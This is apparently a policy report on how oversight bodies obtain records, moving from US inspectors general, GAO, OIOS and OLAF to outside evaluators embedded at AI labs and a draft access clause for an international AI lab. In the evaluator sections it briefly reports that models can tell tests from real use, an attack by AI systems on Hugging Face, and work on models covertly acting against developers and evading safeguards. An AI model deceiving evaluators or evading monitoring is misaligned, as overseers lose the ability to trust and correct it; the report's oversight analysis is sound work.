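The court's reading of the ordinance was reasonable, but the result is awkward. The department that withheld the documents would also have had to go to court to get them, and the head of the administration under investigation had the final decision. Ferguson's power was stronger on paper than the power federal inspectors general have against their agencies. It made no practical difference, because a subpoena is useful only if the person who issues it can also choose a lawyer and file a case.

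### What Congress can do

A federal inspector general's formal remedy for a refusal is to report it to the agency head. The inspector general must then summarize that report in the half-yearly report to Congress, which must also cover any attempt to restrict or significantly delay access. In more urgent cases, the inspector general can use the seven-day procedure for flagrant problems or write to the congressional committees.

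Congress can summon the agency head, hold up nominations or attach conditions to the agency's budget. Such pressure helped get records out of the Chemical Safety Board and the Peace Corps, but in the FBI's case Congress took six years to change the law permanently.

The weakness of relying on Congress is that it doesn't have to act. A committee has many other matters to handle, and its majority may belong to the President's party. An inspector general therefore needs a complaint that politicians want to take up, even when the agency has broken the law.

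Congress also needs to hear about the refusal in time. *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, examined the half-yearly reports of Cabinet departments. The Homeland Security inspector general's report for April to September 2025 took nine months to reach the public, about five months longer than the law allows. The next report, which covers the months when the department cut off a log-in and refused two security briefings, was still unpublished in mid-August 2026. Government shutdowns explain part of the delay, as the office wrote. Congress learned of those refusals from a separate letter the inspector general sent in March. If the office had relied on the regular report, the public would have waited at least five months longer.

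### An auditor with a route to court

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has the remedy that inspectors general lack. It audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress, so its head, the Comptroller General, doesn't work for the people who hold the records.

The procedure is in section 716 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code. If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General writes to its head, stating the legal authority and reason for the request. The agency head has 20 days to answer and must say what the agency is withholding and why. The Comptroller General may then report the refusal to the President, the Attorney General and Congress, among others. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington, through a lawyer of his or her own choosing.

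The Comptroller General can't sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence. The President or the budget director can also block a suit over some other records, such as those of internal deliberations, by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. Neither may delegate the certification.

In the best-known test of the procedure, GAO's Comptroller General, David Walker, sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of whom an energy policy task force had met. The judge dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. He held that Walker lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury. Walker had personally lost nothing, and neither chamber of Congress had authorised the suit or issued its own subpoena. GAO did not appeal.

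In 2017 Congress reaffirmed in the statute that the Comptroller General may bring such cases. This helps against any argument that Congress didn't intend to allow them. It may not help with standing, which is a constitutional requirement that Congress can't waive. The founders of an international organisation can deal with this problem more easily, because they can write into the treaty which tribunal hears disputes over access and who may bring them.

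### GAO's missing records in 2026

GAO's right to sue hasn't stopped agencies from withholding records. Several recent refusals concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order in January 2025. DOGE staff worked inside many agencies' computer systems.

GAO examined whether DOGE staff had completed the required ethics training and financial disclosures. It identified 206 people who had held DOGE positions in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026. But that office and ten agencies didn't provide all the records, so GAO couldn't tell whether the staff had complied, MeriTalk reported. GAO also couldn't establish what type of appointment more than 150 of the personnel held, according to Defense One (2026). The disclosures matter because Elon Musk served in DOGE, and his companies received billions of dollars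 in federal contracts during his time in government.

In September 2026 GAO reported on the security of the data that DOGE had used. It reviewed six agencies but could not establish how far DOGE's access to their systems had gone or whether anyone had followed the security rules. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*).

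Despite some agencies' refusals, GAO found that the Treasury Department had given a DOGE employee access to the government's payment systems without following its own security rules, the Daily Herald reported. Other agencies didn't reply or supplied records slowly.

GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told staff in May that there had been "some outright denials". Some agencies argued that GAO had no authority because the request had come from a ranking member, the most senior member of a committee's minority party (then the Democrats). In other cases, agencies refused to provide data that they had previously supplied without trouble (NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*). Perez later told NOTUS that GAO was working through the access problems, which suggests that it still preferred negotiation to a lawsuit.

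That preference is understandable, because a lawsuit takes years and damages relations with an agency that GAO will have to audit again. After *Walker v. Cheney*, GAO also runs a real risk of losing on standing, which would make the next refusal easier. The threat to sue may therefore not worry an agency much. GAO's more dependable remedy is to publish what it couldn't check and who withheld the records. Readers of the ethics report at least know that records are missing, though not what they contain.

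### What the UN's annual reports can reveal

OIOS can't sue anyone. The UN's internal tribunals hear employment disputes between staff members and the organisation, not one office's request for another office's files.

When someone has refused, delayed or withheld information, the UN oversight office (OIOS) can first "demand compliance". Under the United Nations bulletin of 1994, it makes this demand of "programme managers". That suits a case where a department won't release a file, but is less suited to a refusal by the Secretary-General's own office. The bulletin also doesn't specify what happens if a manager ignores the demand. The head of OIOS may bring any matter to the Secretary-General's attention, and would presumably do so then.

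An individual who refuses could face discipline. The bulletin classes several acts as misconduct, such as knowingly making a false report to OIOS, but doesn't include refusing to answer its questions. The UN's staff rules fill most of this gap by requiring staff to cooperate with authorised audits and investigations. However, the Secretary-General decides whether to discipline anyone, so this remedy works against subordinates but not against the top of the organisation.

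The remaining option is the annual report, which must contain a summary of "any instance where information or assistance requested by the Office was refused". This wording is narrower than the authority to demand compliance, because it leaves out information that someone has "delayed or withheld". A manager who keeps promising to send a file next month has arguably not refused to provide it. The bulletin also requires the head of OIOS to comment each year on the scope of the office's work and the adequacy of its resources, and the head could mention delays there.

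Few refusals have appeared in these annual reports. The reports from 1997 to 2003 mentioned only the dispute with the UN Compensation Commission, although senior officials also obstructed OIOS's work on the Oil-for-Food Programme in those years. Member states that read only the annual reports would have thought the auditors had no trouble with the programme.

For the year to June 2025, OIOS again reported no inappropriate limits on its scope. That report doesn't cover peacekeeping, where OIOS does much of its work far from headquarters. OIOS (2026) covers those operations separately, so a member state looking for refusals has to check both reports.

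A report without refusals might mean that everyone cooperated. It might also mean that managers delayed without refusing, that OIOS avoided requests it expected to fail, or that it decided not to annoy people whose money it needed. The reports from the two periods look much the same, and it took an outside inquiry with access to OIOS's files to find out what had happened in the first period. There is no comparable evidence of hidden obstruction in 2025, and it would be unfair to assume it.

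Figures would be more informative than a general statement. If OIOS published how many requests it had made, how many were overdue and for how long, a reader could spot a department that leaves requests unanswered without ever refusing them. The office would also have less discretion over what to leave out, which would protect its head from pressure to be tactful.

### Discipline and court action in the EU

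EU institutions must ensure that their staff give OLAF "the necessary assistance" without undue delay. Legislators added this duty to the EU regulation in 2020. It covers members and heads of institutions as well as officials. It also binds the institution directly, whereas the older duty to cooperate depends on the institution's own implementing decision.

An official who breaches this duty can face disciplinary action under the EU's staff regulations. OLAF may recommend discipline, and the institution must report back, by a deadline OLAF sets, on what it did. But the institution decides whether to discipline the official, and it seems unlikely to punish someone for withholding a file on a superior's orders.

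OLAF has several ways to bring a stalled case to outside attention. If an investigation is still open after 12 months, the Director-General must explain why to the Supervisory Committee, and again every six months after that. The Director-General also tells the committee when an institution hasn't followed OLAF's recommendations. Once a year, Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet the Director-General to discuss OLAF's work, and they may also discuss its relations with the institutions.

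The 12-month rule is quite useful because it applies to delay, so OLAF doesn't have to prove that anyone refused. Its main purpose is to stop OLAF's own investigations dragging on, but a Director-General who has spent a year waiting for a database can give that as the reason. Twelve months is a long time to wait if someone is deleting the data. The committee also can't order an institution to hand anything over, and it mustn't interfere with investigations in progress.

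Article 17(3) contains the strongest remedy. If OLAF's Director-General considers that a Commission measure "calls his or her independence into question", he or she must immediately inform the Supervisory Committee and decide whether to sue the Commission in the Court of Justice. Nobody in the Commission has to approve the decision. The Director-General serves a single term, so suing cannot harm his or her chances of reappointment.

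It is harder to say which refusals this covers. A Commission order to drop a case plainly would count, but an official's refusal to release one spreadsheet plainly wouldn't, even though it might slow the investigation just as much. A Commission policy of supplying only selected extracts could count if the Director-General persuaded the judges that it let the Commission steer investigations of itself. The drafters were protecting OLAF's independence from the Commission, which it is part of, and they protected its access to information only indirectly.

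If Parliament or an agency refuses access, OLAF depends on the Commission to sue, as the Commission did over the European Central Bank's rules. In 2011 Parliament refused to open its members' offices, and no court ruled on the refusal. The Commission needs Parliament's votes for its laws and budget, so it has reasons to avoid a court case that are unrelated to OLAF's legal position.

Even so, OLAF is better placed than the other two offices to respond to a refusal. A court outside the EU institutions' control has already ruled on their duty to accept OLAF's investigations, and OLAF's head can independently bring at least one kind of dispute to that court.

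### Dismissing the inspector general

All of these remedies depend on the office's head still being in the job to use them. In the United States, the President can remove an inspector general of a large department, and President Trump has removed many since January 2025.

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence e-mail that cited "changing priorities". Agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case that followed. The right to "all records" belongs to whoever holds the office, so these inspectors general lost it when they were dismissed.

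Congress had tried to prevent this. Since 2008 the law had required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice of a dismissal. In his first term Trump dismissed inspectors general with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence, so in 2022 Congress also required a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (Law & Crime). The law still did not require good cause, so the President could remove an inspector general for almost any reason if he told Congress the reason first.

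Eight of the dismissed inspectors general, including those of the Defense, State and Education departments, sued on 12 February 2025, asking the court to declare that they still held their posts. On 24 September, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. A court grants such an order only to prevent harm that money can't repair. If she put them back, Trump could send Congress the required notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later. In her view, being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)).

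This follows from the way Congress wrote the rule, which protects only a 30-day notice period, so the plaintiffs could show a loss of only 30 days. The harm to oversight was larger, because Congress lost the chance to object before the removals took effect, but the inspectors general were suing over their own loss. While they waited for the ruling, Trump nominated successors for four of the eight posts.

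Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled that the President can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The decision overturned a precedent about a century old and applies to most such agencies, according to *Trump's bruising day at the Supreme Court* (Birle 2026).

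The inspectors general's claims could survive the ruling. Congress may still be able to require notice and reasons, because that restricts the President much less than requiring good cause. But after the decision, a stronger protection, such as removal only for cause, looks very hard to defend for officials inside the executive branch. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. By then the inspectors general had won a finding that the President broke the law, but no remedy. They have asked for back pay, among other things, but that wouldn't restore anyone's access to files.

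By January 2026 Trump had removed 22 inspectors general, and more than half of those posts were vacant (Partnership for Public Service). Two removals are relevant here because they followed critical reports. Trump dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development in February 2025, after a report criticized the effort to close the agency. In June, an acting inspector general at the Education Department lost the post after the office told Congress that the department had interfered with an investigation (Government Executive (2025)).

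The timing doesn't prove the motive in either case. But telling Congress is an American inspector general's main remedy, and anyone considering it now knows what happened at the Education Department. That knowledge can deter a successor even if no one makes a threat.

The head of OIOS has better protection, since the Secretary-General needs cause and the General Assembly's approval to dismiss them. Requiring approval protects the head more than requiring notice to Congress, because the dismissal can't proceed without it. A drafter who wants a court to enforce such a rule should also specify that a dismissal in breach of it has no effect, and that the head keeps the post and its access until the court has ruled. Otherwise a court may find the dismissal illegal but not reinstate the head.

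### Losing the staff

An office can also lose the staff who would use its access. A July 2026 analysis by the Partnership for Public Service found that the average Cabinet department's inspector general office shrank by 19% between December 2024 and the end of May 2026. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, these offices issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020 to 2024.

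The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports.

| Inspector general's office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

Staff losses probably don't explain the whole decline. A shutdown closed much of the government for 43 days in October and November 2025, nearly a quarter of the six months the analysts studied. The analysts also counted a report on one facility the same as a report on a whole department. But the pattern across the three offices is hard to explain by the shutdown alone, and an office that has lost a quarter of its staff will usually drop investigations first, because most are optional.

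Congress had protected the offices' money more carefully than their staff. Under section 406, each inspector general sends a budget request to the agency head, and the President's budget to Congress must list that original request beside the President's figure. An inspector general who thinks the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the work can add a comment saying so to the budget. The Transportation Department's inspector general used those words about a proposed 13% cut (Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*).

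This procedure seems to work. The President's proposal for fiscal year 2027 would give inspector general offices in Cabinet departments an average of 12% less than they received in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). Congress has received similar requests before but hasn't let the offices' funding fall on average.

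The staff left anyway, through a government-wide hiring freeze, offers of paid resignation and layoffs. None of these needed a budget line that Congress could reject. They also reduced the number of people who could request information, so agencies had fewer requests to refuse. An inspector general can hire only within the civil service rules, and a protected budget can't be used to recruit auditors when hiring is barred.

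OIOS faces a milder version of the same pressure. The UN's Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which advises the General Assembly on the office's resources, noted that OIOS was working with reduced budgets proposed in September 2025 as part of a wider UN reform. Other UN departments took cuts too, so this isn't evidence of retaliation. But fewer auditors may be asking for records, in which case a fall in refusals would be poor evidence that managers had become more cooperative.

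## Access rights that AI labs and AI laws grant today

No international AI lab exists yet, so nobody has tested an access clause inside one. The nearest examples are agreements from the autumn of 2026 that let outside evaluators work inside two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. By law, the EU can demand information from companies that supply AI models and can test the models itself, while California and New York mostly require companies to submit reports.

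Unlike the access clauses of the three public offices, the agreements grant access only while the contract lasts and only to what it lists. An evaluator whose contract lists four databases has to negotiate for access to a fifth, while an inspector general who needs an unfamiliar kind of record can cite the words "all records", though the agency may still resist.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

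Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious harm in that time. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use. Apollo's example was an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

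In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

### METR at Anthropic

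On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see the unpublished material instead and publish their conclusions. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

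Anthropic lets METR's staff use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. The fullest account of the terms is in Ukrainian, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Defining access this way is clever because nobody has to list the systems, and the right extends to new ones as the company builds them. The weakness is that management decides what its own risk teams may see, so it could narrow METR's access by narrowing theirs.

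Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. That should avoid most arguments about relevance, since evaluators can ask employees directly. But this encouragement is weaker than UN staff's duty to cooperate with OIOS, and an employee who declines to talk apparently breaks no rule.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. In 2016, Congress likewise separated what inspectors general may access from what they may publish.

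These terms are a clear improvement on what METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic block publication. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic asked for minor changes but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

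### What Anthropic redacted in November

The redaction rights mattered much more on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, when METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this assessment, which is far wider than the categories it had announced in October. The two sides may have agreed the terms of this assessment separately. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

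That reason is serious, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace of progress could help its competitors do the same, and a safety evaluator should hardly want that. However, the reason also applies to nearly everything an assessment of research speed would examine.

Although the redactions removed much of the evidence, METR could still tell readers what kinds were missing and whether its conclusions depended on them. It was also free to publish conclusions that were awkward for the company. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

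Readers, including legislators, have to take that conclusion largely on trust. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. METR's agreement gives access only to METR, so a parliament cannot use it to see what METR saw. By comparison, when a US department vetoes an inspector general's inquiry, Congress keeps its own right to demand the records.

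### Who can end METR's access

Both Amodei and the company have compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work full time inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but banking law gives bank examiners their access, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

Gyges makes this objection more strongly, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He wrote in September, before Anthropic published the terms, but the later ban on vetoing reports doesn't resolve his objection. The ban protects reports that METR has the access to write, but not later ones if Anthropic withdraws that access. Withdrawing it would embarrass the company, particularly after such a public promise. That is probably a real deterrent, though it would be weakest when the company had something worse to hide.

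Gyges also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses. Money is less of a problem, since METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. But evaluators whose work depends on access can be reluctant to lose it even when the company doesn't pay them.

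### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each on its own subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of each one. Two of the assessors also published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

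| Assessor | What it examines | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
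| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

These agreements settle most questions of relevance before the work starts. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Transluce may ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI thus has the position that the Homeland Security department's lawyers wanted in 2026, except that Transluce agreed to it.

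But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined to provide and how this affected its conclusions. That is more useful than OIOS's yearly summary of refusals, because readers will see each refusal next to the finding it weakened.

OpenAI also has more control over whom the assessors meet. It can screen and approve Transluce's embedded staff. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought conversations with staff mattered because "they tell you what you're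 missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the list and that no standards exist for such work.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This is reasonable, since an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But the rule is most restrictive when an employee knows about a problem that management denies. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

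OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information, though it can't ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a large gap, because the main argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise before release.

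Transluce first raises a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to the company's executives and finally to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted report. The committee is a better place to complain than the manager who refused a request, but it is still part of the same organisation. Transluce's published terms provide for no court or outside arbitrator.

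### How far the terms have moved

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz considers the agreements a retreat from the promise, but credits OpenAI for choosing credible assessors without being forced to. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

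Apollo and Transluce can now tell the public how much they were allowed to see, which outside testers could not do under OpenAI's contracts of a year earlier. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces extracts from those contracts. Testers needed the company's written approval before they published anything, and confidential information included the output of any unreleased model and even the terms of the contract.

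Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company then approved what METR could disclose.

Some of OpenAI's new agreements are very short. Its pilot with Transluce lasts six weeks, and many federal agencies would take longer than that to answer an inspector general's first difficult request. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

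### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, access rights that don't depend on a company's consent. These rights apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make a request.

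Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also require access to the model through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, and to source code. Article 92 therefore settles the question of direct access, which the American and UN clauses leave open.

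A provider that refuses, intentionally or through negligence, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to incomplete or misleading answers. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. None of the three public offices can fine anyone, but a fine works better against a company than against a government department, which would pay it with public money.

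Requests under both articles must serve the purposes of the Act, so a provider can argue that the Commission doesn't need a particular file. Neither article lets officials enter a building or question employees. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so a company could argue that the Commission's powers don't cover a model it has only used internally. The AI Office might answer that the duty to manage serious risks begins during development, but the wording of the definition gives the company's argument some support.

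Providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026. At the end of 2026 those powers are about five months old, too new for a disputed request to have led to a court judgment like the one that settled OLAF's authority over the European Central Bank. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

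### Reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

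None of this gives a state office the right to inspect the company. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, and must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law gives officials no routine way to read it. The attorney general could probably subpoena it, but only when investigating a suspected violation, much as OLAF's access depends on a suspicion.

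The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to granting an access right. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let state officials obtain a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, but like California's, it is mainly about what companies must disclose.

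California also protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These rules partly make up for the lack of access, because an employee can reveal what a company left out of its report.

But a company can comply fully with an incident-reporting law and still tell the state nothing about an incident it failed to notice. OpenAI's plan for METR's assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes a search for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

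## An access clause for an international AI lab

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate access with companies that already existed. Governments founding a joint AI lab could put a right of access in its statute before the lab had managers who could object. Several groups have published plans for such a lab, but the most concrete plan has no access clause for an internal safety body.

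### What the published plans provide

That plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. One or more private companies would develop the AI under contract, in data centres spread across the founding countries. Each founding government could shut the data centres down with a kill switch. But the draft treaty does not give any safety body inside the project a right of access to records or premises, so a government worried about a training run could stop it without being able to find out whether stopping it was necessary.

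*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a single international facility under "constant oversight", with a way to abort training if a model shows signs of dangerous capabilities. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank CFG, would add two independent expert boards to a board of member states. The overseers in both designs would still need a right of access to what they oversee.

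The closest proposal to an access clause for an international lab is for a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI. A civilian board of technical experts would approve large training runs and have the same access to data centres, information and staff as onsite contractors. This is short and practical, but management decides what contractors may see, which is also the weakness of METR's terms at Anthropic.

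Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a special inspector general for the project and cites the Inspector General Act as a precedent. If the project were a defence contract, the Defense Department's existing inspector general could oversee it. That would be quick to arrange, but the Secretary of Defense might be able to veto oversight of most of the project.

### A draft clause

The clause below was written for this reference, using some wording from the three public texts. No government or lab has adopted it, and a treaty lawyer would certainly want changes.

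1. The safety authority has a right of timely access to all information, in any medium, and to all assets that relate to the lab's work. These include model weights, checkpoints, training configurations and logs, evaluation results, transcripts of AI agents' work, records of computing use, incident reports and records of decisions. The list is not exhaustive.
2. The right extends to material that a contractor or member state holds for the lab, and to the sites where they keep it. The lab may not place work with a contractor or at a member state's site until that contractor or state has accepted this clause in writing. Member states shall help the authority's staff to enter sites on their territory.
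3. The authority decides what is relevant to its work. It may ask for material without a suspicion of wrongdoing or an open inquiry. Anyone affected may complain to the tribunal that a request falls outside the authority's mandate, but a complaint does not suspend access.
4. The lab shall give the authority standing, read-only access to its systems, the means to write and run its own searches, and enough computing power to test the lab's models. Management may not monitor what the authority searches for. The authority shall examine model weights where the lab keeps them and may not remove a copy.
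5. The authority's staff may enter any office or data centre that the lab uses, at any time and without notice. They may speak in private to anyone who works for the lab, and that person shall cooperate. Identity and safety checks may not delay entry by more than one hour.
6. This clause prevails over any other rule, contract, privilege or duty of confidentiality. The only exception is a provision of this statute that names the safety authority and expressly limits its access. Nothing in this clause allows the authority to publish information that another rule protects.
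7. This clause applies to every unit of the lab, including the director's office, the security team and any panel that approves models for release. The authority may examine and report on such a panel's judgments but may not replace them.
8. Only the director may refuse or postpone access, and only to specific material, where access would be likely to reveal a confidential source or disrupt the response to a security breach that is under way. The director shall send signed reasons to the authority and to every member of the governing board within five days of the request. If the reasons do not arrive in time, the authority has access.
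9. The authority may challenge a refusal or delay before the tribunal, through a lawyer of its own choice. The lab shall preserve the material from the time of the request. The tribunal may order access. If it has not ruled within 15 days of the challenge, the authority may inspect the material until it does. While the lab disobeys an order, it may not train, use or release the model concerned.

### Scope and relevance

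Paragraph 1 combines the American "all records", the UN's "assets" and OLAF's coverage of any type of medium. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are hardly "records" as the Inspector General Act of 1978 used the word. Section 406 of Title 5 of the US Code mentions "data in any medium" and "any tangible thing" only in its paragraph on subpoenas, which inspectors general can't use against federal agencies. A lawyer could ask why Congress left those words out of the paragraph on access.

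Several items on the list come from work on auditing private labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors see accounts of computing use, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs as well as the models. The list has to stay open-ended because the technology changes quickly. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

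Paragraph 2 replaces the American phrase "available to", which was open to dispute when Homeland Security's intelligence office withheld briefings on other agencies' programmes. The duty on member states follows Article 3 of the European Union regulation, which obliges them to help OLAF inspect companies. Under Forethought's plan, contractors would build the AI, so a clause limited to the lab's own files would mostly cover administrators' files. Contractors and host states have to accept the clause before the lab moves its work to their sites, because the lab will have far less bargaining power afterwards.

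Paragraph 3 is a response to the Homeland Security lawyers, who demanded a justification for each request. It also omits OLAF's requirement of a suspicion, because that requirement would prevent routine checks. The tribunal still enforces the limits of the authority's mandate through the complaint procedure. The inquiry continues while a complaint is pending, as it does with complaints about OLAF.

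### Log-ins and visits

The right to standing access in paragraph 4 has no exact model in the three texts. It responds to the immigration agency's decision to revoke the auditors' log-in. The ban on monitoring searches keeps suspects from learning of an investigation.

The authority would need the computing power because an auditor's laptop can't run a very large model. Section 406 is a modest precedent, since it requires agency heads to give inspectors general office space, equipment and communications facilities. The equivalent at an AI lab would be much more expensive. The statute would probably need to reserve a share of the lab's computing power for the authority, because management could otherwise ration it.

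The authority's staff could have standing access at a terminal inside the building instead of through an outside connection. They would have to work this way if the lab followed Hastings-Woodhouse's recommendation to disconnect the data centres used for training from outside networks.

Evidence from arms control gives some support for combining continuous access with visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to check on each other. The study recommends monitoring computing continuously, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

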